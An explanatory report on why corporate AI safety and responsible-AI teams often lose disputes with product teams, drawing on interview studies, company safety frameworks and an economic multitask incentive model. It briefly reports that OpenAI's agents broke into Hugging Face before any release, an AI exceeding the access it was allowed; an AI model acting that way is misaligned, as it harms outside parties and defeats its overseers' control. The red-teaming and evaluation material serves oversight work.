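# Why responsible AI and safety teams inside companies often lose disputes with product teams

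## What are these teams, and who decides whether a product launches?

Most large companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to find and reduce the harm their products may do. Their job titles mention responsible AI, ethics, trust and safety, alignment or preparedness, and "safety team" here means any such group. They work beside product teams, which build and ship a product and are responsible for its use, revenue or delivery date. The product manager sets the product team's priorities and schedule, and usually decides what the engineers will fix before launch.

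Disputes begin when a safety team asks for something that loses the product team time, money or users, such as a later release date, another round of tests or the removal of a feature. The product team bears those losses immediately, while much of any harm from the product falls on users or on people who never used it. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-makers an externality. The safety team seldom makes the final decision, and who does varies with the company and the product.

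### Four kinds of safety team

Responsible AI and fairness teams deal mostly with everyday uses of AI, in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. The most common tasks in those studies were fairness testing (checking whether a system treats some social groups systematically worse than others), making a model's output explainable, and documenting how the company built and tested a system. On an ordinary day, a team member might compare a model's error rates for men and women, write up the gap and ask an engineer for better training data.

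Trust and safety teams deal with misuse. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its staff write the rules on what customers may do with its models, monitor how people use the models and how they behave, act against violations, and pass what they learn to the teams preparing the next model. Much of this work starts after launch.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including in situations the developers did not foresee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to reporting alignment evaluations for every model its risk reports cover. It also plans systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour that combine interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) with red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points).

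Catastrophic-risk evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or could speed up AI development itself. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model goes through automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a dangerous capability. The biological tests cover the making of a weapon from idea to release, including whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Staff may follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks on the model by human experts. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

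A fairness specialist usually has to persuade an engineer or a product manager about one feature, while an evaluator of catastrophic risk may have to persuade the chief executive about the company's next flagship model.

### How companies came to have them

Most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI in 2018, according to Deng and colleagues. Public anger at the industry was high. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited the personal data of Facebook users, and Google was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that it later dropped. Companies published AI principles and hired social scientists and engineers to apply them. The anthropologist Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf interviewed some of the new recruits and called them "ethics owners". According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), they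 included responsible AI leads, civil liberties leads and heads of policy, product and legal teams. Some had been engineers and others came from law, social science or the humanities.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that many companies had published AI ethics principles but relatively few had changed much in how they operated. Scholars use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation says and what it does, or between what it does and the results it promised. In the early years, a developer might discover a bias by chance and raise it informally with a colleague. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023 companies have increasingly created dedicated posts and standard procedures for this work, though the change is incomplete.

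A second wave followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Older reviews had typically covered one model with one defined use, but users can ask a chatbot for almost anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote its first internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019, revised it in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). It has now rebuilt the whole document to cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

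Developers of the most capable models also began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before further development or release. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a first framework that set up a Preparedness team and an advisory group and tied deployment to levels of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

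These began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

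### From idea to release

Take an invented case: a product manager wants a chatbot to remember what each user told it in earlier conversations.

At first this is only a proposal. Executives decide whether to give it engineers and a budget, and they weigh it against a target. The target is often the company's North Star metric, the single number it uses to judge its success, such as daily users. Changing the plan is easy at this point because nobody has written any code. Yet Ali and colleagues found that ethics reviews often took place only when a product was ready for launch, so teams had to make changes just before a deadline. Some companies have since tried to hold the first conversation earlier. In 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, its central safety unit, started a programme that offers early guidance on new capabilities, such as memory, that formal policy may not yet cover.

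During development, the product manager controls how engineers spend their time, including how much goes to safety work. The product side may also draw up the first list of risks. For MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, the development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. Microsoft's employees also answer a short set of factual questions about each generative AI project, and software uses the answers to assign the project's requirements. A careless or overly optimistic answer could leave a risky feature with too few requirements, which is presumably one reason Microsoft has added quality controls.

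In the next stage, evaluation, product teams at Microsoft run the baseline tests, and central teams add their own for high-impact systems. The company's central red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. This suggests that the red team never tests most launches. Safety staff may be in charge of the tests, but someone else usually sets the release date they work to.

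The launch review is the set of checks a product goes through before release, and it may be advisory or binding. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day, so very few can be debated at length. Microsoft reserves closer scrutiny for what it calls Sensitive Uses, which are systems that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It received more than 450 such cases in the same year, roughly a quarter of all those since 2019. The chatbot with a memory might qualify if people in distress were likely to confide in it.

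At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews frontier models using one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. A model with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which makes a new kind of threat possible, must have them during development.

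The product manager, or an executive higher in the same reporting line, usually decides whether to launch an ordinary feature. For a frontier model at OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision and also controls the resources for any further safeguards. Control of the budget, schedule and launch decision therefore tends to stay with product managers and executives throughout, while the safety team contributes evidence.

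After release, trust and safety staff take over much of the work. They watch for abuse with automated filters, human reviewers and investigations. Companies also keep plans ready for incidents, and Microsoft has 13 of these playbooks. A safety team now has evidence from real use, which is harder to dismiss than a forecast. But users have grown attached to the feature, and the engineers who could change it have moved on to the next one.

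Public release is no longer the only step that requires a safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. The Hugging Face break-in is much of the reason for this, since it showed that a model can do damage before any customer has access to it.

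### Advice, review and the power to halt

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a clear example. Under the company's April 2025 framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The group cannot reverse a decision, but the board can, and a board committee can review decisions and demand reports.

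A required reviewer has more power, because the product cannot go ahead until the review has taken place. The product manager therefore has to hand over information and leave some time for it. Microsoft's pre-release checks and the stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 are of this type. A required review does not settle the outcome, though. If the reviewer objects, the matter may go to someone more senior, who can override the objection and proceed anyway.

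Halt authority is a formal right to stop or delay a launch until a stated concern is resolved. Anthropic comes close to granting this right. Its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions on development and deployment, and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision together. The policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for a disagreement between the two. The officer can block a release if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can overrule them.

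A company's promise to halt risky work does not give its safety team the right to stop a launch. In OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme for company disclosures, Microsoft states that it will pause development and deployment when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI likewise undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Both promises take effect only when somebody judges that a risk is too high. At OpenAI, the power to accept remaining risk belongs to leadership, who also want the model released. Such a promise still helps a safety team, which can cite it when arguing against a launch.

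### Where the team sits

A team's position depends on whom it reports to and where it sits in the company, as well as on its formal powers. Microsoft combines a central unit, the Office of Responsible AI, with "champions" in the product groups who help colleagues apply the company's standard day to day. The programme's leaders report regularly to a committee of the board, and a council of senior executives oversees the work every quarter.

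A central unit does not depend on the product manager for its budget, but it can be far from the work, and Ali and colleagues warned that such teams may end up in a silo. Specialists inside a product group hear about the chatbot's memory early in its design, but they may report to the person whose schedule they would disrupt. A team that reports to the board avoids both problems, but directors tend to see decisions late. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they have approved a risk report. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that exist anyway.

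A reorganisation can weaken a safety team by moving it from one of these places to another, even if its formal powers stay the same. Ali and colleagues used the term "ethics entrepreneurs" for employees who lack authority and rely on persuasion and alliances to get changes made. These employees lose much of their influence when their allies move to other teams.

### What counts as losing

A safety team loses a dispute when the product ships with a risk that the team wanted removed. In the simplest case, a manager or executive overrules the team's objection and launches the product.

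Consulting the safety team too late has much the same effect as rejecting its advice. Suppose the team first sees the chatbot's memory feature a week before launch and concludes that it should never store what users say about their health. That change would mean rebuilding the storage system, and the launch date is already public, so there is no time to follow the advice even if nobody rejects it.

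A team can also get a weaker fix than the one it asked for, such as a notice in the settings menu instead of a limit on what the chatbot stores. Whether this is a loss depends on the risk that remains. If the notice works, the team got what it needed with less disruption to the product. Some advisers compromise in their first request. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, commits to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

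Finally, employees may never raise a concern. One employee told Ali and colleagues that pressing loudly for more brakes on AI development was "a risky thing to do." People who expect to lose, or to be punished for speaking up, may keep quiet or ask only for what they think they can get.

An override is the most likely of these to leave a written record, so counting overrides will understate how often safety teams lose. The count will also miss informal wins, such as when a product manager drops a bad idea because a colleague from the safety team showed disapproval in a meeting. A loss does not prove that the safety team was right, since some of the harms it feared would never have happened.

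## What do studies of these teams find?

Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 studies in August 2026, and more than 120 of those studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This count doesn't measure how often teams lose disputes, because it includes a study whether the people in it lost every argument with a product team or only complained about their budget.

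The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they stopped finding anything new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed, observed or ran workshops with people in industry. The oldest study dates from 2019 and the newest from August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are reviewing it as insiders.

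Safety work has low priority, which mostly means it gets too few people and too little time. Companies assign their software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, so few are left for fairness testing. In two recent studies, safety staff said their deadlines left time only for superficial bias checks. Leaders also resist requests that would cost money or delay a launch, according to many papers. Startups do worse than large companies in all these respects, because they are struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

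Lack of training may be part of the explanation, along with low priority. More than 120 papers report that people who do this work often lack the training for it. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one measured. Others tried to remove sex bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, which does not work if other data reveal a person's sex. A product manager has some reason to discount a finding if the person presenting it cannot explain it. Low priority and lack of training are hard to separate, since a company that cares little about this work will probably not pay for much training.

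### What has improved since 2019

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them were volunteers who did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Companies mostly acted when the press or a regulator pushed them, so some staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model being prepared for release. For one interviewee who raised such issues, the question "Whose job is this?" kept coming up.

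Many companies now have engineers, designers and policy analysts in dedicated responsible AI posts. Some have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and some have set up steering committees to oversee them. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of the software toolkits for testing fairness, but participants in the later ones use these tools routinely and adapt them to their own products. A few practitioners have performance targets that include the quality of their documentation.

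Most claims of progress compare different people at different companies, so a difference between two samples could be mistaken for a trend. Vaast avoided this problem in a study cited by Deng and colleagues, interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they thought that people in their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but people can take an issue seriously and still rank it below meeting a launch date.

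Safety teams have grown more in number than in power. Complaints about low priority appear in the papers from 2019 through 2025. Researchers have proposed review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical experiments, to involve several departments and some outsiders in the riskiest decisions. These boards are still rare, and they often lack clear authority or a fixed place in the development process.

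### Why goodwill does not settle disputes

Two sets of interviews, both conducted before 2024, show how a company can hire safety staff and still not follow their advice. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, mostly at large companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023, when product teams were hurrying to add generative AI.

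Safety staff in the earlier study mostly found product teams agreeable, but trouble started when the work required time or money, which the product manager controls. Fixing a fairness problem may require a new dataset or workers to relabel the old one, and the evaluation itself takes time. If the company had set nothing aside for ethics work, staff tried to persuade the product team to pay for it from the project's budget. One woman who had worked at a large company recalled that teams liked her suggestions but said they had no time because they had to get to launch.

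Managers higher up could have settled these cases in the safety team's favour, but they had little reason to. A former engineer told Sanna Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Ali, who led the study, gave more examples in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). In some cases the ethics team asked for a delay to fix a problem and the manager in charge declined. In others the product team did not want to work with the ethics team, which had no authority to insist on a review.

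Some managers saw nothing to dispute. One director who did not work on ethics bristled when the researchers asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said he had never needed to, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Late consultation made all this worse. Staff had good experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, when a suggestion could still change the product's direction. But they could not always plan ahead, because product teams sometimes kept release dates secret even from colleagues. One applied scientist, brought in three months before launch to reduce the harms of a high-priority product, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company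 had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so formal rules do not by themselves give the safety team much influence.

### Finding a problem is easier than getting it fixed

Ahlawat and colleagues found that safety staff had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them. Conflict begins when staff propose a fix, because a fix may remove a feature or delay the release, while a measurement doesn't require the product team to change anything. At one company, the ethics team got a fairness metric added to the software that engineers use for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Engineers could then see how a change affected fairness as well as the business. Even so, an interviewee said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem from including it.

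Even measuring a problem can depend on the product team's help. One ethics team could not get access to the version of the system that customers would use, and had to write its own scripts to collect the outputs. Many interviewees could talk at length about how they identified and measured a problem, but they often admitted that they knew little about what happened to their findings afterwards or how the product team reached its decision.

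One scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw this capability as an exciting selling point and refused to limit it. After some discussion, the product team kept the capability but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team lost on the point it had raised, but the product was probably safer than it would have been without the dispute. This case is hard to count as a win or a loss, and most real disputes may well be similar.

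Product teams also tend to prefer quick patches to repairs. Before public demonstrations of its new products, one company blocked a list of terms across all its systems, which broke some of them. Another interviewee thought product teams would choose such a patch "9 times out of 10" if responsible AI staff were not involved, though that figure is only an impression. Several people who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before launch about problems that later made the news. These accounts may be skewed, since people remember warnings that came true better than those that did not.

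Safety staff usually have the harder case to make. A product manager can promise more revenue by the end of the quarter, but safety staff can't point to a harm that never happened. As a result, companies mostly act on concerns that the law, product quality or a public crisis already gives them a reason to address. The researchers call this "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company can release. One manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was virtually no way to get it done.

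Not everyone on these teams wanted the final say. Many saw their job as supplying accurate analysis and thought they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs for a whole product. One person who was frustrated by the compromises still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. But at the workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings, several groups called for the power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the veto. Attendees had chosen to come because they cared about responsible AI, and many did not work in industry, which may explain some of the difference.

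### Red-teamers under pressure not to win

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from before companies widely used generative AI. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI systems or work closely with people who do. Some worked for technology companies, some for outside testing firms, and five were university researchers. Their accounts are very similar to the American ones.

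Eleven of them described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, in four cases just before the public release. Serious findings were unwelcome by then because acting on them could mean rebuilding the system. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to save a lot of trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the back end of a weather prediction system and found that it could pause the sensors connected to the AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. Both men faced this pressure even though they worked for outside firms that test other companies' systems.

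Testers also tended to be junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

These accounts suggest that the pattern extends beyond American companies and fairness work. But they come from a small group with an average age of 26, most of whom had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Junior staff see the order to stop but seldom hear the discussion that led to it.

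### What happens when persuasion is the only tool

Safety staff who cannot give orders rely on personal contacts. An early hire on a new ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that building relationships with product teams took up much of the job, because the team could only learn which systems needed an audit through those contacts. This can work, but it takes time away from audits and leads staff towards product teams that are already sympathetic, so they may have little contact with a team that has a risky product and no interest in ethics.

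It also means that each reorganisation can disrupt the work. An intern at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had three different bosses in three months and could not find out what others had already tried. Managers reorganised teams in the hope of small improvements, much as they would adjust a product.

When no procedure requires anyone to object, those who do take a personal risk. A man who had started the ethics work at his previous company said he left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle if a problem appeared close to launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. He added that the people who have to deliver such news are often too junior to make the decision. In the 2019 interviews, several people told Rakova and colleagues that their seniority got their concerns heard, so the same warning may be taken less seriously from someone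 more junior.

Interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and members of ethnic minorities. Those who had experienced discrimination often felt obliged to speak up, and some faced more hostility when they did. The 25 interviews were too few to measure the difference, but it matters because part of the field's purpose is to prevent discrimination.

### Do the teams exist only for show?

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", which means inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to look good. The idea of decoupling helps make this charge more precise, because the gap it describes can occur in two places.

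Staff may not follow a company's policy, or they may follow it faithfully and still fail to achieve its purpose. Sociologists have long illustrated the first problem with a school whose principal announces a new way of teaching but is not in the classroom to see whether anyone adopts it. Both problems could arise if a company required a privacy review for the chatbot with a memory. The product team might skip the review, or it might complete every form while the chatbot still stores what users say about their illnesses.

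Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, whose theory Ali and colleagues apply, argue that gaps between practices and their goals have become more common. Outsiders now watch organisations closely, and a company that plainly ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so companies make sure to carry out the procedures their policies require. Outsiders find it much harder to check whether those procedures work, especially when the goal, such as fairness, is hard to measure. In one example from red-teaming in China, an expert tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand forbidden terms, writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of them. Even if the test is thorough, a harmful answer that contains none of the terms will pass.

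The main improvement since 2019 is that more companies have rules and more people follow them. There is much less evidence that products have become safer as a result. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and committees could turn into "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the company releases.

Ali and colleagues found that safety teams do affect products, but inconsistently. Staff got changes made with some product teams and failed with others, depending on who was on the team, what those people cared about and who had allies in middle management. Teams that existed purely for show should have almost no effect, so the researchers consider "ethics washing" too simple an explanation. One interviewee also pointed out that the company's leaders must have supported the work to some extent, or the team would not have existed.

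This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the teams achieve nothing, but a weaker one to doubts about why companies have them. A company could set up a team to protect its reputation, hire people who believe in the work, and end up with improvements that its executives never planned. Executives who badly wanted consistent results would be unlikely to rely on individual employees' powers of persuasion, and the researchers suggest that the teams' lack of authority may reflect a role that was symbolic from the start. Interviews with staff cannot show whether a company is sincere but has not yet given its team any power, or is cynical and has a team that does some good anyway.

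It is also possible that everyone involved is sincere. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people who lead ethics work inside technology companies, and concluded that the industry's older beliefs might absorb their commitment to ethics. Those beliefs are meritocracy (talented people rise to the top and deserve to decide), technological solutionism (technology can fix social problems) and market fundamentalism (the market is the best judge of what to do).

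The later interviews contain something like each of these. Some product teams resented advice from the ethics team because they thought they understood their own systems best. Engineers who learned about fairness toolkits asked what score they had to reach, as if fairness were a technical specification. Many ethics staff presented their work as a way to improve the product, sometimes because they believed it and sometimes because that argument worked. A company can take ethics seriously in this way and never discuss harms that don't affect its product's success.

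### What nobody has counted

The closest figure to a loss rate comes from a survey of people who audit AI systems. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that 80% of the auditors surveyed had made recommendations that companies did not implement. The figure counts auditors, not recommendations, so it includes an auditor who had 99 of 100 recommendations adopted as well as one who had none adopted. The research also covered external auditors, who are in a different position from a company's own safety team.

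Most of the other evidence comes from interviews. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 106 used them, with an average of 27 people per study. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how these disputes feel to safety staff, but they have seldom watched one take place. They have also heard much less from product teams, who might remember the same disputes as sensible decisions about minor risks.

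Many of the people who know most about these disputes cannot talk to researchers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four of the 25 did not allow a recording. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Lawyers may guard the worst cases most carefully, which would make companies look better in the studies than they are. But people who are content in their jobs have little reason to spend an hour on a call about obstacles, which would bias the results the other way. Ahlawat and colleagues included some people who had lost their jobs in layoffs, who may be more bitter or just freer to speak.

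The agreement among more than 120 papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. The field is small, and researchers often recruit through their own contacts and then ask participants to suggest others, so some of the same companies, and perhaps the same people, probably appear in several studies. Still, the complaint comes up in surveys as well as interviews, and in several countries, so it is probably not confined to one social circle.

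The largest gaps in this research concern the AI systems where the stakes may be highest. Most of the 161 studies deal with older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that it is unclear whether the earlier findings apply to how such companies develop their models. Evaluators of catastrophic risk could fare better or worse in disputes with product teams than the fairness specialists in these studies.

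Nobody has counted all the disputes at even one company and recorded how each ended, so the share that safety teams lose is unknown. The studies support "often", but that could mean a third of the time or nine times in ten. A proper count would also need a comparison with other departments, because every department has some requests refused. If product teams turned down the security department just as often, the explanation would have less to do with ethics and more to do with how companies treat anyone who slows a launch.

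A company could start by using records it already has to measure how often it overrides agreed limits. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that where the testing software includes a bias metric, the ethics team should track how often a product change exceeds the limit and still gets approved. This would only cover harms that have a metric.

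## Why do metrics and promotions favour shipping?

The product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about mostly liked their safety colleagues but often turned down their requests. This can happen without anyone being callous. A missed launch date is obvious on the day, and a new feature's effect on the number of daily users shows up within weeks. A harm that a delay would have prevented may appear a year later or never, and people outside the company may suffer most of it. Employees who respond sensibly to what their employer notices will therefore tend to ship.

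### What earns a promotion

*Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and a survey of about 300 people in product jobs in several countries. Only 19% of the survey respondents said their organisation had clear incentives for using generative AI responsibly.

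One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, found it "really scary" that everyone might be shipping AI products that nobody could audit. Jae also said that product managers get frustrated when they can't get promoted because a product is stuck, since "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another interviewee, Jack, said that people look at their written targets and see only growth and speed. Jack thought management would have to tell employees that it would measure them on responsibility too. Safety staff also told Ali and colleagues that careers depended on launch deadlines and North Star metrics.

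Survey respondents who named a lack of incentives as a problem reported more business pressure, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with 3.43 for everyone else. They were also a little more uncomfortable raising concerns (3.13 versus 2.79). Respondents answered all these questions in one sitting, so some of the link may come from unhappy employees who marked everything as a problem.

The 19% figure is a rough guide at best. Only about half of the survey respondents were product managers, and only a fifth worked in information technology. The question covered any use of generative AI, including drafting emails, so many answers have little to do with launching an AI product. Respondents ticked the items their organisation had, and some who left "clear incentives" blank may not have known whether it had them. Google supported the research, according to *The playbook for responsible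 generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025), a summary by the study's lead author, though the finding is unflattering to the industry. The interviews agree with the survey, so rewards for caution seem to be uncommon, but how uncommon they are at the companies building the most capable models is unknown.

### Everyone assumes that someone else is checking

Product managers might feel responsible for caution even when it isn't rewarded, but many of those interviewed assumed that another team was handling it. Peter said that because so many teams had to approve a product before release, he trusted them to have judged it responsible, and admitted that this "may be a cop-out". When the interviewer asked Danny about his company's AI principles, he looked them up on Google during the call.

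When several people could act, each is less likely to, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A safety team can make this worse, because product managers may assume from its existence that somebody has dealt with the problem, while the safety team waits for them to bring it in. Unclear expectations add to this. In the survey, 77% said they or their team did not know what responsible use looked like. That figure may be too high, because 27% ticked "none" on the same list of challenges, so some people must have ticked both.

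The interviewers asked every product manager for specific things they or their team had done to use generative AI responsibly. Almost all the answers were small actions that barely slow a launch, such as keeping private data out of outside companies' models or checking that the web addresses a chatbot gave them were real. The researchers call these "micro-moments" and noticed that hardly anyone described anything as drastic as delaying a product. They suggest that product managers may rarely get the chance to take a bold stand, or may not feel able to.

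Where leaders had spoken up for responsible AI, respondents were 3.72 times more likely to work with specialists in it, and bias testing was 2.38 times more likely. Leadership may well have a large effect, but some of the gap probably reflects company size. Product managers at a startup with no responsible AI staff have no specialists to work with, whatever the founder believes.

### When an employer can measure only one of two tasks

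Economists had a theory of this problem long before companies had responsible AI teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, open with a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which paying for test scores can have the effect that opponents feared.

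The model can be applied to a product manager who spends *a* hours on shipping and *b* hours on preventing harm, both of which are valuable to the company. The company has a rough measure of shipping, *x*, which equals *a* plus random noise, but it has no measure of *b*. Pay is *F* + *kx*, where *F* is a fixed salary and *k* is the bonus rate. How hard the manager finds the work depends only on the total hours, *a* + *b*, and each additional hour is harder than the last. But people don't mind working a certain amount, say 40 hours, and will do that much for the salary alone.

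With no bonus (*k* = 0), the manager works 40 hours and doesn't care how they are divided between shipping and prevention, so the company can ask for the best split. If the company adds a small bonus for shipping, each hour moved from prevention to shipping earns the manager *k* without adding to the total hours worked, so the manager moves every hour. Total effort rises, because the bonus also makes some overtime worthwhile, but prevention falls to zero. If the product is worthless without any prevention, the best bonus rate is zero, even for a manager who doesn't mind financial risk.

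In most jobs the two tasks compete less completely than this. Suppose that each extra hour of shipping displaces *s* hours of prevention, and that one more hour is worth *A* to the company if the manager spends it on shipping and *B* if it goes on prevention. The best bonus rate is then

*k* = (*A* − *sB*) / (1 + *rvc*)

In the bottom half, *r* is the manager's dislike of risk, *v* is the variance of the noise in the measure, and *c* is how steeply the manager's personal cost rises with more shipping. The bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisier, because pay then depends more on luck. The top half matters more here, as an example with invented values of $300 for *A* and $400 for *B* shows. If an hour of shipping displaces half an hour of prevention (*s* = 0.5), the top half is 300 − 200 = $100, and a modest bonus makes sense. If it displaces 48 minutes (*s* = 0.8), the top half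 is 300 − 320 = −$20, and the company would do better with no bonus. So however accurately the company can measure shipping, whether to reward it depends on what else the manager would have done with the time.

If work on prevention instead made shipping easier for the manager, *s* would be negative, and a shipping bonus would encourage both prevention and shipping. This may be why safety staff succeed more often with requests that also save the product team trouble, such as a request to check for flaws before engineers build on them.

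Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model could explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A builder with such a bonus would rush the details that nobody can write into a contract. Commercial builders do work under deadline clauses, and their clients can specify and check quality more easily, which fits the model but doesn't prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that home renovation plans change halfway through, which would make a deadline clause useless.

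A few of the model's assumptions fit technology companies badly. It best describes pay for steady effort over a month, a quarter or a year, whereas a promotion takes longer and depends on a boss's judgement. A good boss might notice preventive work that no metric records. People also have consciences, and the product managers' micro-moments suggest that preventive work seldom stops entirely. The model still supports a weaker but useful prediction that the checks that take the most time from shipping will be dropped first.

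### Would splitting the job solve it?

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how an employer should divide many tasks between two workers. One should take the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives, and the other should take the easiest to measure, with stronger incentives and a heavier workload. The employer can then reward output without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure work.

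This is close to what a technology company does when it sets up a safety team beside its product teams, and it may be the best economic argument for having one. But the model assumes that the employer can group tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that producing output and maintaining quality cannot always be separated. Safety often cannot be separated from output either. A safety team can by itself test the chatbot with a memory, but only the product team's engineers can rebuild how it stores what users say about their health. The split leaves the part of prevention that takes the most work with the people who have the strongest reason to skip it. The model also does not cover disputes between the two workers, because neither needs the other's help.

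An employer that can't measure performance well can also use rules to forbid activities that compete with the work it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. Similarly, a required launch review prevents a product manager from gaining a week by skipping the safety check, even though it doesn't reward them for safety.

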